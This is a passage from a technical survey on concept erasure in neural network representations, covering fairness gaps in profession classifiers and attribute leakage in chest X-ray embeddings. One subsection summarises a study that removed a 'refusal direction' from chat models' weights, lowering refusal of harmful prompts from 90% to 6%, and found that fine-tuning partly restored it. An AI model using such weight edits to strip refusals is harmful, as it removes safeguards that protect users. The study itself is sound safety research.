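Instead of removing a single direction, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly removed the directions a linear probe found until a new probe did no better than chance or the procedure reached its limit. On parity and a similar task, this eliminated 78% to 98% of accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of at most 4%. Removing one direction had caused a loss of only 0% to 4.9% because the removal was incomplete.

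The test is harder to complete in pretrained models, whose vectors have more dimensions. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M for parity and then removed 256 of its 768 dimensions. The model lost 71% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 2.4% when a random subspace was removed. But across the pretrained models and tasks, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the budget ran out. Comparisons on the bracket task also need a limit on the number of dimensions removed, because a 128-dimensional transformer lost 59% of its accuracy above chance when 100 random dimensions were deleted.

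In one run on a four-layer Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, INLP removed 23 directions, after which a new probe for parity was right 51.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model still solved its task, which is to output the parity, with no loss of accuracy. The erased vectors must therefore still have contained the parity in a form that the rest of the model could use.

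The erasure came after the last block, so only a normalisation step and a linear output layer remained. Even these could be enough to recover the concept, because normalisation is nonlinear and a thresholded linear score can be far more accurate than a probe trained with cross-entropy, as it was for the 200 people whose groups had equal means. Whatever the reason, unchanged behaviour and a probe at chance did not together mean that the model had stopped using the concept, or that it had never needed it.

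Changing the concept in the input is a better test of whether the model uses it, as with the birds shown on both land and water. In the astronomy study, the researchers replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob or an extended blur of the same total brightness. The R² for redshift fell from 0.931 to 0.556 with the blob and to 0.766 with the blur, both below the 0.869 the model achieved without any image. The blob hurt predictions most for the most spread-out galaxies, and the blur hurt them most for the compact ones, as expected if the model uses spatial extent. Repeating the swap with the eraser in place would show whether the remaining layers still use spatial extent.

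## A classifier retrained or fine-tuned after erasure

A frozen language model can recover an erased concept only through computations it already performs. Training changes those computations, and most people who use erased vectors train something on them, such as a new classifier. The owner of an edited network may also fine-tune it later on other data. Whether linear guardedness still holds depends on which weights the training changes.

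| Retrained part | Do the group means stay equal? | What the guarantee still limits |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier on fixed erased vectors | Yes | Average scores, but not decisions |
| A nonlinear classifier on fixed erased vectors | Yes | Only the linear scores before the first nonlinear step |
| The encoder that produces the vectors | No, unless someone refits the eraser | Nothing until the refit |

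The two "yes" entries apply to the data used to fit the eraser. If a recipient trains a classifier on vectors from people outside that data, the classifier can also use the small linear residue that He and colleagues measured on new faces.

### Refitting the profession classifier

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues applied a linear profession classifier to BERT's vectors for the biographies. The gap below is the difference between the classifier's true-positive rates (rates of correct classification) for women and men, measured as in *Null It Out*.

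| Profession classifier | Vectors | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before erasure | Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| The same classifier, unchanged | Erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Refitted after erasure | Erased | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The paper is not entirely clear about the middle row. Belrose and colleagues first write that they fitted the classifier on the erased vectors, but then report different results for "re-fitting" it on the same vectors. The 77.3% and the 0.084 most likely come from the classifier fitted before erasure.

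Refitting regained 0.8 of the 2.0 points of accuracy lost to erasure, but it also undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. By this measure, a company that keeps its old classifier gets a much fairer result than a recipient who trains a new one on the same vectors. Erasure also reduced the correlation between the old classifier's gaps and the proportion of women in each profession from 0.867 to 0.392. The paper doesn't report this correlation for the refitted classifier.

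### How a gap returns while the means stay equal

Refitting did not break linear guardedness, because the vectors stayed the same. The guarantee simply asks little of a new classifier. Let the eraser be r(x) = Qx + c, and let C again be the covariance between X and Z, so that QC = 0. A linear score with weights w on the erased vector equals

w·(Qx + c) = (Qᵀw)·x + w·c

This is a linear score on the original vector, with weights v = Qᵀw. These weights are perpendicular to C, since v·C = w·QC = 0. If Q deletes only the direction of C, every v perpendicular to C equals Qᵀw for some w. Training a linear classifier on the erased vectors is therefore the same as training it on the original vectors with each profession's weights restricted to be perpendicular to C.

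BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, and the restriction removes one degree of freedom for each profession. The average score for "nurse" must be the same for all women as for all men, but the scores of female and male nurses can still differ. Placing the eraser in front of the old classifier also produces weights that obey the restriction, but they have not been optimised under it. Refitting searches all the permitted weights for those with the lowest loss, and the loss has no term for the gap.

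A small example shows how the gap can grow. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of female nurses, male nurses, female surgeons and male surgeons. The erased vectors have two coordinates, each of which is +1 when it points to "nurse" and −1 when it points to "surgeon":

| Group | First coordinate is right | Second coordinate is right |
|---|---|---|
| Women in either profession | 70% | 100% |
| Men in either profession | 70% | 60% |

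Both coordinates average zero for women and for men, because the nurses and surgeons in each group cancel out. The vectors are therefore linearly guarded against gender. An old classifier that relies on the first coordinate is 70% accurate and has no gender gap. If errors in the two coordinates are independent within each group, a logistic regression refitted on both gives the second more weight, so the sign of the second coordinate decides every case. Accuracy rises to 80%, but the new classifier identifies all the female nurses and only 60% of the male ones.

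In BERT, the refitted classifier presumably relies more on features that help identify a profession and also differ between women and men in that profession. Belrose and colleagues did not examine which features received more weight.

### Erasers that a retrained classifier cannot tell apart

The set of permitted weights depends only on the directions that an eraser deletes, not on what it does with the rest. Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections delete the same subspace but produce different outputs, linear classifiers trained on the two outputs make identical predictions for every input. This holds when the classifiers are trained without a penalty on the weights and the loss has a single best solution.

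Their proof constructs an invertible linear map between the two sets of erased vectors. Two inputs become identical under either projection exactly when their difference lies in the deleted subspace, so each output of one projection corresponds to exactly one output of the other. Any weights for one version can therefore be converted into weights that give the same scores on the other, so the lowest achievable loss is the same for both, and the single best solution must give the same predictions.

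In the earlier worked example, LEACE replaced the point (x₁, x₂) with (x₁, x₁), and deleting the second coordinate replaced it with (x₁, 0). Weights (w₁, w₂) on the LEACE version give the score (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and weights (w₁ + w₂, 0) give the same score on the version with the second coordinate deleted. LEACE's smaller edit therefore gives a retrained classifier no advantage.

When a concept has two values, LEACE, SAL and mean projection all delete the direction of the difference between the group means, so the theorem covers them. It does not cover INLP, which deletes many more directions. This helps explain why INLP roughly halved the gap in *Null It Out* even though Ravfogel's team retrained the classifier.

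In the 28-profession experiment described earlier, Holstege and colleagues also retrained the final layer. Their comparison includes their own eraser, SPLINCE, which keeps linear guardedness and preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Eraser | Accuracy, old classifier | Gap, old classifier | Accuracy, retrained | Gap, retrained |
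|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31 | 14.20 | 81.55 | 14.24 |
| SAL | 78.35 | 13.26 | 81.47 | 12.90 |
| LEACE | 81.07 | 12.12 | 81.62 | 13.13 |
| SPLINCE | 81.11 | 12.36 | 81.64 | 13.27 |

With the old classifier, SAL lowered accuracy by almost 3 points and LEACE barely lowered it. Retraining the classifier removed this difference. It also reversed about half of the small reduction in the gap that LEACE had achieved. Belrose and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger scale in their BERT experiment.

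### The effect of a penalty on the weights

Holstege and colleagues used a penalty in this comparison, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Most practitioners also use one, usually L2 regularisation, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength. With this penalty, the theorem fails because the same score can require larger weights on one version of the vectors than on another.

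In the worked example, a classifier needs the weights (s, 0) to produce the score s·x₁ after the second coordinate is deleted, and the squares of these weights add up to s². After LEACE, it can use (s/2, s/2), whose squares add up to s²/2. Suppose the target is x₁, the loss is the squared error and λ = 1. Minimising (1 − s)² + s² gives s = ½ after the deletion, and minimising (1 − s)² + s²/2 gives s = ⅔ after LEACE. The penalty shrinks the useful score more when the eraser leaves it in fewer coordinates. In a representation with many features, unequal shrinkage can change which profession scores highest.

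To test this, Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise professors and varied how strongly the label correlated with gender. SPLINCE did better than LEACE and SAL when the correlation was strong and the penalty substantial. As they reduced the penalty towards 0.0001, the differences between the erasers became indistinguishable from zero, as the theorem predicts. On the full set of professions, the erasers performed indistinguishably even with the penalty, perhaps because gender and profession are less strongly related there.

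The choice of eraser can also matter if training stops before it reaches the optimum, or if no optimum exists. Logistic regression has no optimum when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, because larger weights then always lower the loss.

### A nonlinear classifier trained from scratch

The theorem does not extend to a network with a hidden layer. Such a network can recover an erased concept, as the probes on face embeddings did, but it has to learn the nonlinear pattern during training, and the erasure might make that harder.

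Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, measured how hard it is to learn an image's label after erasure. They applied LEACE to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs sorted into ten classes, and to two similar datasets, with the class label as the concept. They then trained networks to predict that label from the erased images. Since the erased classes had equal means, the networks had to learn from patterns other than differences in class means.

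They trained each network on progressively larger parts of the dataset and measured the area under the validation loss curve, which is larger when a network learns more slowly. LEACE raised both this area and the final loss for every type of network. In the CIFAR-10 test with normalised pixels, the area rose from 7.14 to 8.49 for a plain fully connected network, but only from 5.09 to 5.20 for ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network. Widening the networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not make the erased images easier to learn.

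This fits a known tendency of neural networks to learn differences in means first, then differences in covariance, then more complex patterns. LEACE removes the differences in means, which delays learning but doesn't prevent it. These networks were trained to predict the erased concept itself, so their training directly rewarded recovering it.

Quirke and Belrose also tried a stronger eraser, QLEACE, which gives every class the same mean and covariance. It transforms each class differently, which left traces of the label in more complex statistics. ConvNeXt V2 and another modern network, Swin V2, learned very slowly for about 16 passes through the data. Their loss then dropped sharply and ended below the loss on the unedited images.

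### Fine-tuning the encoder before the eraser

Unlike retraining the classifier alone, fine-tuning the encoder changes the vectors that reach the eraser. An eraser fitted before fine-tuning still deletes the old direction, but the group means may now differ along another one.

In the worked example, the vector is (X₁, X₁ + Z) and LEACE copies the first coordinate over the second. If fine-tuning adds Z/2 to the first coordinate, the old eraser outputs X₁ + Z/2 in both coordinates. The average of this value is ½ when Z = +1 and −½ when Z = −1, so a linear predictor can beat a constant guess. Refitting the eraser on the new vectors would make the two averages equal again.

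The size of the leak depends on how far the mean-difference direction turns. If the cosine of the angle between the old and new mean differences is c, deleting the old direction leaves √(1 − c²) of the new difference's length, which is 31% for c = 0.95 and 97% for c = 0.25.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) studies DINOv3, an image encoder, fine-tuned to recognise individual animals. The researchers trained linear probes to predict an animal's sex from the encoder's layers before and after fine-tuning. The cosine between the two probes' directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last.

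These figures do not directly measure leakage, because a probe's weights need not point along the difference in means. The researchers also warn that the cosine can be low even when the concept is otherwise intact. They applied probes from one version of the encoder to the other and concluded that fine-tuning had preserved the representation of sex through most of the network and reshaped it near the output. Erasers for classification tasks are usually applied near the output, so they are the most likely to become outdated.

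### Debiasing before fine-tuning

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), which predates LEACE, studied the related question of whether reducing bias in a pretrained model also reduces it in classifiers fine-tuned from that model. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on one task with a training objective that penalised bias, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on another task without that objective. They reported that the reduction in bias could carry over.

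In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from editing vectors instead. They estimated a subspace associated with bias in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and subtracted each word embedding's projection onto it. They then fine-tuned the model to predict professions from biographies without pronouns. The edit reduced the pretrained model's association between pronouns and professions, as intended.

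The fine-tuned classifier hardly changed. Surgeons whose biographies had used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those whose biographies had used "she". Steed and colleagues also multiplied the subtraction by as much as 50, and the pattern of gaps across professions still had a correlation of 0.96 with that of the unedited model.

Steed and colleagues attribute most of the downstream bias to the fine-tuning data, based on a regression analysis. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in a profession was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true-positive rates. A model with random initial weights developed a similar pattern of gaps, so the classifier could learn the bias without pretraining. But balancing the numbers of women and men within each profession did not help the pretrained model, and they suggest that the contexts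 in which words appear also carry the bias.

This experiment does not test linear guardedness, because the edit removed an estimated subspace from the word embeddings without making the group means equal. It does show that an edit near the input can meet its own criterion while the fine-tuned model's decisions remain as unequal as before.

### A deleted direction and a behaviour that returns

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, examined both the weights and the behaviour of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They studied refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, and estimated a refusal direction d from the difference between mean activations on two sets of prompts. In the three Llama models, they removed d from every matrix that writes to the model's running vector for each token, replacing W with W − ddᵀW. In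 the other two models, they only weakened it, by amounts that varied between layers.

On average, the edit lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers, about 0.1% of which are refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%. In unedited models, the same training raised it from 90% to 94%.

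After training, the weights had regained only about 1% of their original strength along d, so restoration of the deleted direction does not explain the result. Training had changed the weights more along d than along random directions, but this change was nearly perpendicular to the pattern that the edit had removed.

Edits survived some training runs better than others. After a run of reinforcement learning on different data, the refusal rate was only 7%. Glass and colleagues also strengthened a direction that makes answers brief, which cut their average length from 108 to 61 tokens. Fine-tuning on OpenOrca, which contained little that rewarded longer answers, raised the average only to 69. The two training runs used different data and settings, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning preserves edits better.

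It is unclear how refusal returned. Fine-tuning may have reused circuits that the edit had not touched, or built new ones. Glass and colleagues did not estimate a new refusal direction after fine-tuning, so they could not rule out that the information was linearly readable along a direction other than d. Measuring d alone would not detect this. They recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

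### Whether training learns a nonlinear code

Belrose and colleagues proposed applying concept scrubbing during pretraining or fine-tuning, so that a network would have to learn without linear access to a chosen concept. They left open whether gradient descent would respond by encoding the concept nonlinearly. The answer depends partly on whether the training procedure refits the eraser as the encoder changes.

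Training can get around a fixed eraser more easily, without a nonlinear code. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the erased vector. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the encoder's output is Qᵀg, and its component along C is zero because C·Qᵀg = (QC)·g = 0. Training therefore has no gradient to move the outputs along the deleted direction. It can still have one along the other directions, and a new difference in means there passes through the eraser, as X₁ + Z/2 did.

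An eraser refitted at every step removes each new difference in means as it appears. Suppose the network is trained to predict the erased concept. If only a linear classifier follows the eraser, the equal-means theorem implies that no encoder can bring the loss below that of a constant guess, so learning a nonlinear code does not help. If a hidden layer follows, an encoder can bring the loss close to zero by arranging its outputs like the four-point example.

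In the Waterbirds experiment described earlier, the nonlinear code for the background grew stronger because the encoder's later layers came after the refitted eraser and the background helped the network predict the bird label.

The hand-built ReLU network in the previous section showed that a nonlinear code can survive even concept scrubbing, but training might not find one. The slower learning that Quirke and Belrose observed suggests that training would find such a code less readily than a linear one, and they erased the concept only once, at the input.

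## A hospital data recipient who knows the diagnosis

A recipient needs the task label W for the training examples to train a classifier on erased vectors, so they often have both the vectors and W. Linear guardedness concerns only the vectors. An attacker who also has W can compare people with the same task label and check whether the vectors still separate those with the concept from those without it.

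He and colleagues also study a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays instead of the images. Recipients may use the embeddings to detect pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse, but the hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to drain the air, so a tube reveals an invasive treatment as well as a diagnosis. The attacker could be a participating hospital that knows which of its own patients have tubes. It would train a probe on their embeddings, then use it to find tubes among other hospitals' patients.

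The X-rays come from CANDID-PTX, a dataset from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand in which experts outlined each pneumothorax and chest tube:

| | Chest tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. The difference, β ≈ 0.77, measures how strongly the task and the concept are associated, and would be zero if they were unrelated.

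A strong association can also lead a detector to rely on the drain instead of the disease. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a pneumothorax detector on another dataset, where 80% of the test cases already had a drain. Its AUROC was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without, although untreated patients are the ones in danger. The gap depends on the model. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) found a smaller one, 0.840 against 0.812, for probes on a different encoder, MedCLIP.

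### What the diagnosis reveals by itself

Someone who knows the diagnosis can guess the tube without seeing any vector. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, call this imputation. They tried to identify Hispanic patients in hospital records and counted how many of the 100 most likely candidates were correct. With 5,000 known records, imputation got 62% right and an attack that inspected a trained model got 64%. With 50 known records, imputation got 24% and the attack got 50%. To judge an attack, we therefore need to know how well the attacker could have guessed without it.

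*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) calls the same quantity fundamental leakage, because a user who agrees to reveal the task label cannot hide what can be inferred from it. Conditional leakage is the additional leakage from the vectors, meaning any dependence between X and Z among people with the same W.

Ranking X-rays by diagnosis alone to detect tubes gives an AUROC of ½ + β/2 ≈ 0.886, because the AUROC of a two-valued label is ½ plus half the difference between its rates in X-rays with and without tubes.

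He and colleagues prove that if the vectors add no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, no attacker can exceed this ceiling. An attack that scores above 0.886 therefore proves conditional leakage. A lower score does not rule it out, because an attacker who sees only the vectors might be poor at inferring the diagnosis but still good at spotting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

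He and colleagues measure this directly with a conditional AUROC, which compares only X-rays with the same diagnosis, so 0.5 is chance. It is the average of the AUROCs for the two diagnosis groups, weighted by the number of pairs in each. The 170 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax account for about 53% of the weight, because each can be paired with 15,871 X-rays without a tube.

### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

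The law of total covariance implies that the hospital's vectors cannot linearly guard the tube both across all patients and within each diagnosis while remaining useful to a linear detector.

Let q be the share of people with W = 1. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares with the concept among people with W = 1 and W = 0, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean vectors of these two task groups. Write c₁ and c₀ for the covariance between X and Z inside each group. The overall covariance C is the average covariance inside the groups plus the covariance between the group averages:

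C = (1 − q)c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The last term is present because the task groups differ both in their mean vectors and in how common the concept is.

Suppose that X linearly guards Z both overall, so C = 0, and within each task group, so c₀ = c₁ = 0. Only the last term remains, so it must be zero. If task and concept are associated, ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ, which forces μ₁ = μ₀. By the equal-means theorem, applied to W, no linear predictor can then detect the diagnosis better than a constant guess. Vectors that still support a linear detector must therefore violate one of the two conditions. LEACE enforces C = 0, so if its output still supports a linear detector, that output must covary with the tube inside at least one diagnosis group.

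An invented set of 200 patients makes the cancellation visible. Half have a tube, and β is 0.6. Each vector has two coordinates, the first equal to 1 for a pneumothorax and the second equal to 1 for a tube. (The last column belongs to an eraser described below.)

| Diagnosis | Tube | Patients | Original vector | After LEACE | After Task-Conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Yes | 80 | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
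| Pneumothorax | No | 20 | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| None | Yes | 20 | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |
| None | No | 80 | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |

LEACE makes the second coordinate constant. The first coordinate still averages 0.8 for patients with tubes and 0.2 for the others, so LEACE lowers it by 0.3 for everyone with a tube and raises it by 0.3 for everyone else. Both averages are now 0.5, but anyone who knows that a patient has a pneumothorax can tell whether the patient has a tube, because the first coordinate is 0.7 with a tube and 1.3 without. The covariance of this coordinate with the tube is −0.096 within each diagnosis group, which the between-group term of +0.096 cancels.

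The shift also makes pneumothorax harder to detect. A treated pneumothorax used to score 1 point higher than a clear X-ray without a tube, and now scores 0.4 (1 − β) higher. An untreated pneumothorax rises by the same amount relative to a clear X-ray with a tube, but there are only 400 such pairs, compared with 6,400 pairs of a treated pneumothorax and a clear X-ray without a tube.

In real data the scores are noisy, so a smaller gap means more ranking errors. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and a gap of Δ standard deviations, the AUROC for the pairs whose gap shrinks falls from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2). With β = 0.77, an AUROC of 0.90 would drop to about 0.62.

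Conditional leakage can occur without the association that the conflict requires. For a two-valued concept, LEACE deletes a single direction. If a tube shifts the vectors along different directions in patients with and without a pneumothorax, one deletion cannot remove both shifts, even when β = 0.

### Two audits that pass and a tube that remains visible

He and colleagues tested this with RAD-DINO, an image encoder. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained it on 838,000 medical images without any text in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*. When linear probes were used to detect chest tubes on CANDID-PTX, the area under the precision-recall curve was 90.8 out of 100 with RAD-DINO's embeddings, compared with 58.2 for the best of the six other models.

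He and colleagues split the X-rays by patient, as they had split the faces by person. The figures are AUROCs:

| Test | Original | After LEACE | After Task-Conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker who sees only the vectors | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
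| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE column passes two standard audits. A linear probe on the fitting data scores exactly 0.5, as it must. An attacker who sees only the vectors reaches 0.804, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis, so comparing the two shows no excess leakage. Yet an attacker who knows the diagnosis separates patients with tubes from those without at 0.771. He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis to measure noise and got an upper limit of about 0.58.

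Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) make this baseline comparison in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They trained an encoder for sending images over noisy channels, with smiling as the task and gender as the concept. Their attacker guessed gender with 54.8% accuracy, against 58.0% for someone who sees only the smile label, and they concluded that access to the vectors reveals no more than the task prediction. The comparison cannot establish this, because an attacker can do worse than the label alone and still tell women from men among people who all smile. The vectors may well leak little, though, since the eraser removes mean differences within each task label.

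Part of the linear attacker's 0.606 on the X-rays comes from estimation error on new patients. To isolate the rest, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that the hospital releases, so LEACE's guarantee held exactly for those embeddings. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. Erasing within each diagnosis lowered these to 0.502 and 0.483. The leak that the covariance argument predicts is therefore real but small for linear attackers. Most of the 0.771 comes from nonlinear signal, which linear erasers don't cover.

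After LEACE, the linear pneumothorax probe's performance fell by 0.176, while the nonlinear probe's fell by 0.021. About 73% of the linear loss came from pairs of X-rays that differ in tube status. The linear probe ranked a treated pneumothorax above a clear, tube-free X-ray about 95% of the time before erasure and about 61% afterwards, when treated cases had become harder to detect than untreated ones. The nonlinear probe, a small network, could still recover most of the diagnosis because LEACE's guarantee restricts only linear models, whether an honest recipient or an attacker uses them.

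Part of the probe's decline comes from losing a shortcut. On the original embeddings, its pneumothorax score ranked tubes at 0.909, above the 0.886 ceiling for a score that reflected only the diagnosis. The probe was therefore relying on the tube, much like the detector that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined.

A different remedy increased conditional leakage. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) regresses embeddings on protected attributes and subtracts the fitted part. In its tests on chest X-rays, the AUROC for predicting a patient's sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. But when He and colleagues applied the method to tubes, a nonlinear attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP, a biomedical encoder trained on images and text.

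This happens because the subtraction uses each patient's true tube status. Suppose an embedding contains only the diagnosis, 1 or 0, and β is again 0.6. The method subtracts 0.6 from the embedding of every patient with a tube, which makes the averages of the two groups equal. The embedding of a patient with a pneumothorax is now 0.4 with a tube and 1 without, so the method has added tube status to embeddings that contained only the diagnosis. LEACE cannot do this, because it receives only the embedding and so changes identical embeddings in the same way.

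### Erasing the tube within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE, which drops the condition C = 0 and requires c₀ = c₁ = 0 instead. With M again the whitening matrix and μ the overall mean, the eraser is

r(x) = x − M⁻¹P′M(x − μ)

This is the LEACE formula with a different projection. P′ projects onto the space that Mc₀ and Mc₁ span, so the eraser removes at most two directions. Among all affine erasers that satisfy the new condition, it changes the vectors least. The hospital needs labels for both tube and diagnosis to fit the eraser, but can then apply the same map to every new X-ray without labels. The encoder of Eid and colleagues instead keeps one projection per task label and has to predict the label to choose a projection.

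In the table of 200 invented patients, Task-Conditional LEACE leaves the first coordinate unchanged. It replaces the second with 0.8 for everyone with a pneumothorax and 0.2 for everyone else, the proportion of each group that has a tube. Patients with the same diagnosis get identical vectors, so the released vectors contain exactly the same information as the diagnosis.

Task-Conditional LEACE gives up global linear guardedness. When c₀ = c₁ = 0, the covariance formula shows that the vectors' covariance with the tube is (ρ₁ − ρ₀) times their covariance with the diagnosis. A linear probe can therefore guess tubes across the whole population. On the real X-rays, the attacker who sees only the vectors scored 0.804 against the other eraser and 0.857 against Task-Conditional LEACE, so Task-Conditional LEACE would look leakier in an audit of that kind. Within diagnosis groups, the scores for the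 two erasers were about the same, at 0.767 and 0.771.

In return, the linear pneumothorax probe recovered to 0.865, undoing about three quarters of LEACE's damage. Preserving the tube shortcut does not explain all of this recovery, since the probe also improved from 0.808 to 0.854 at separating untreated pneumothoraces from clear, tube-free X-rays. The nonlinear probe improved little because LEACE had done it little damage.

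The method does not improve privacy over LEACE in this test. A linear attacker scored slightly higher against it (0.624) than against LEACE (0.606), and only among patients without a pneumothorax. In that group, the eraser had about 100 tubes from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. With two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, the best attacker's conditional AUROC was 0.025 and 0.023 higher than after LEACE. He and colleagues had set an equivalence margin of 0.0785, which reflects measurement noise and not how much extra leakage a patient should accept.

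The hospital also has to name the attribute it wants to hide. Stadler and colleagues prove that if the input never determines the task label with certainty, any representation that is highly useful for the task reveals more about some other attribute than the label does.

Conditional guardedness does have an advantage when a recipient's patients differ from the hospital's own. Suppose that at another hospital only half of the patients with tubes have a pneumothorax, while the vectors for each combination of diagnosis and tube stay the same. In the invented example, the LEACE coordinate would then average 0.2 for patients with tubes but still 0.5 for the others, so global guardedness would fail. Within each diagnosis, the means for patients with and without tubes would still be equal. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* tested the corresponding conditions on whole distributions.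 As the difference in base rates grew, the gap in positive rates under global alignment rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the gap in error rates under alignment within each class stayed small (0.05 at first and 0.03 at the end).

### A sealed test on faces

The X-ray study covers only one pair of attributes, and exploratory runs had already used its data. For a broader test, He and colleagues returned to the 85 pairs of face attributes in CelebA, whose association |β| ranges from 0 to 0.684. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and did not use the test images until the main experiment.

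After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the encoder, so a recipient who knows the task label could still predict the erased attribute well. Population-level and conditional audits differed by only about 0.003 on average, because most pairs are weakly associated. The difference grew with |β| and reached 0.008 to 0.010 in the most strongly associated third of pairs.

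Using only embeddings from before erasure, the normal-distribution formula also explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in the linear probe's loss from erasure on images that differ in the erased attribute. On the X-rays, it had predicted a loss of 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128. A hospital could therefore estimate this loss before applying global erasure.

The hypothesis was that Task-Conditional LEACE would reduce this loss without raising conditional leakage beyond the margin. Leakage stayed within the margin, and conditional AUROC was 0.004 to 0.009 lower than after LEACE. The loss also fell, from 0.011–0.014 to 0.0044–0.0069, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.039 for the four encoders. But the plan included twelve tests, and the Holm correction for multiple testing raised these p-values to between 0.056 and 0.109, so the hypothesis failed by the rule He and colleagues had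 set.

The pattern behind the failure fits the theory. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, the new eraser removed about two thirds of the loss. In the least associated third, there was almost no loss to remove, and deleting a second direction made the results slightly worse. This comparison was only descriptive, so a test restricted to strongly associated pairs would need new data.

### Full independence and the fairness conflict

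Requiring the vectors to be fully independent of the tube, a stronger condition than LEACE's linear one, does not resolve the conflict. Let the task label W and the tube indicator Z be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let the released representation be X = W XOR Z, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. X equals 1 half the time whether Z is 0 or 1, so X is independent of Z. An attacker can therefore learn nothing about Z from X alone, or from W alone. But someone who knows both X and W can compute Z exactly, since Z equals X when W = 0 and 1 − X when W = 1.

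The same problem arises in the four-point example, where Z depends on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. If W records the sign of x₁ and the hospital releases only x₂, the release is independent of Z, but a recipient who knows W can always recover Z from it.

In the XOR example, the task and concept are unrelated. When they are associated, any release that is fully independent of the concept but still informative about the task must have conditional leakage. Suppose a detector flags 90% of pneumothoraces and 5% of other X-rays, whether or not there is a tube. In CANDID-PTX it would flag 80% of the X-rays with tubes and 14% of the rest, only because pneumothorax is more common among patients with tubes. The difference is β × (0.90 − 0.05). If β is not zero, the detector could remove this difference only by flagging X-rays with and without a pneumothorax equally often, or by treating patients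 with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube.

In fair classification, this is the conflict between independence (demographic parity) and separation (equal error rates across groups). When a binary label is more common in one group than another, no informative classifier satisfies both. Global and within-diagnosis guardedness apply these two criteria, respectively, to average linear scores.

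*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* measures the same effect for nonlinear erasure. On a Dutch dataset with unequal base rates, aligning the groups' overall distributions cut the AUROC for predicting group membership from 0.77 to 0.52, but among people with the same label it remained at 0.79. The gap in error rates grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and task AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Aligning the distributions within each label instead reduced the within-label AUROC for group membership to 0.56, with an error-rate gap of 0.03 and a task AUROC of 0.89. On two chest X-ray tasks with sex as the concept, however, overall alignment halved the gap in error rates and lowered task AUROC by only 0.01.

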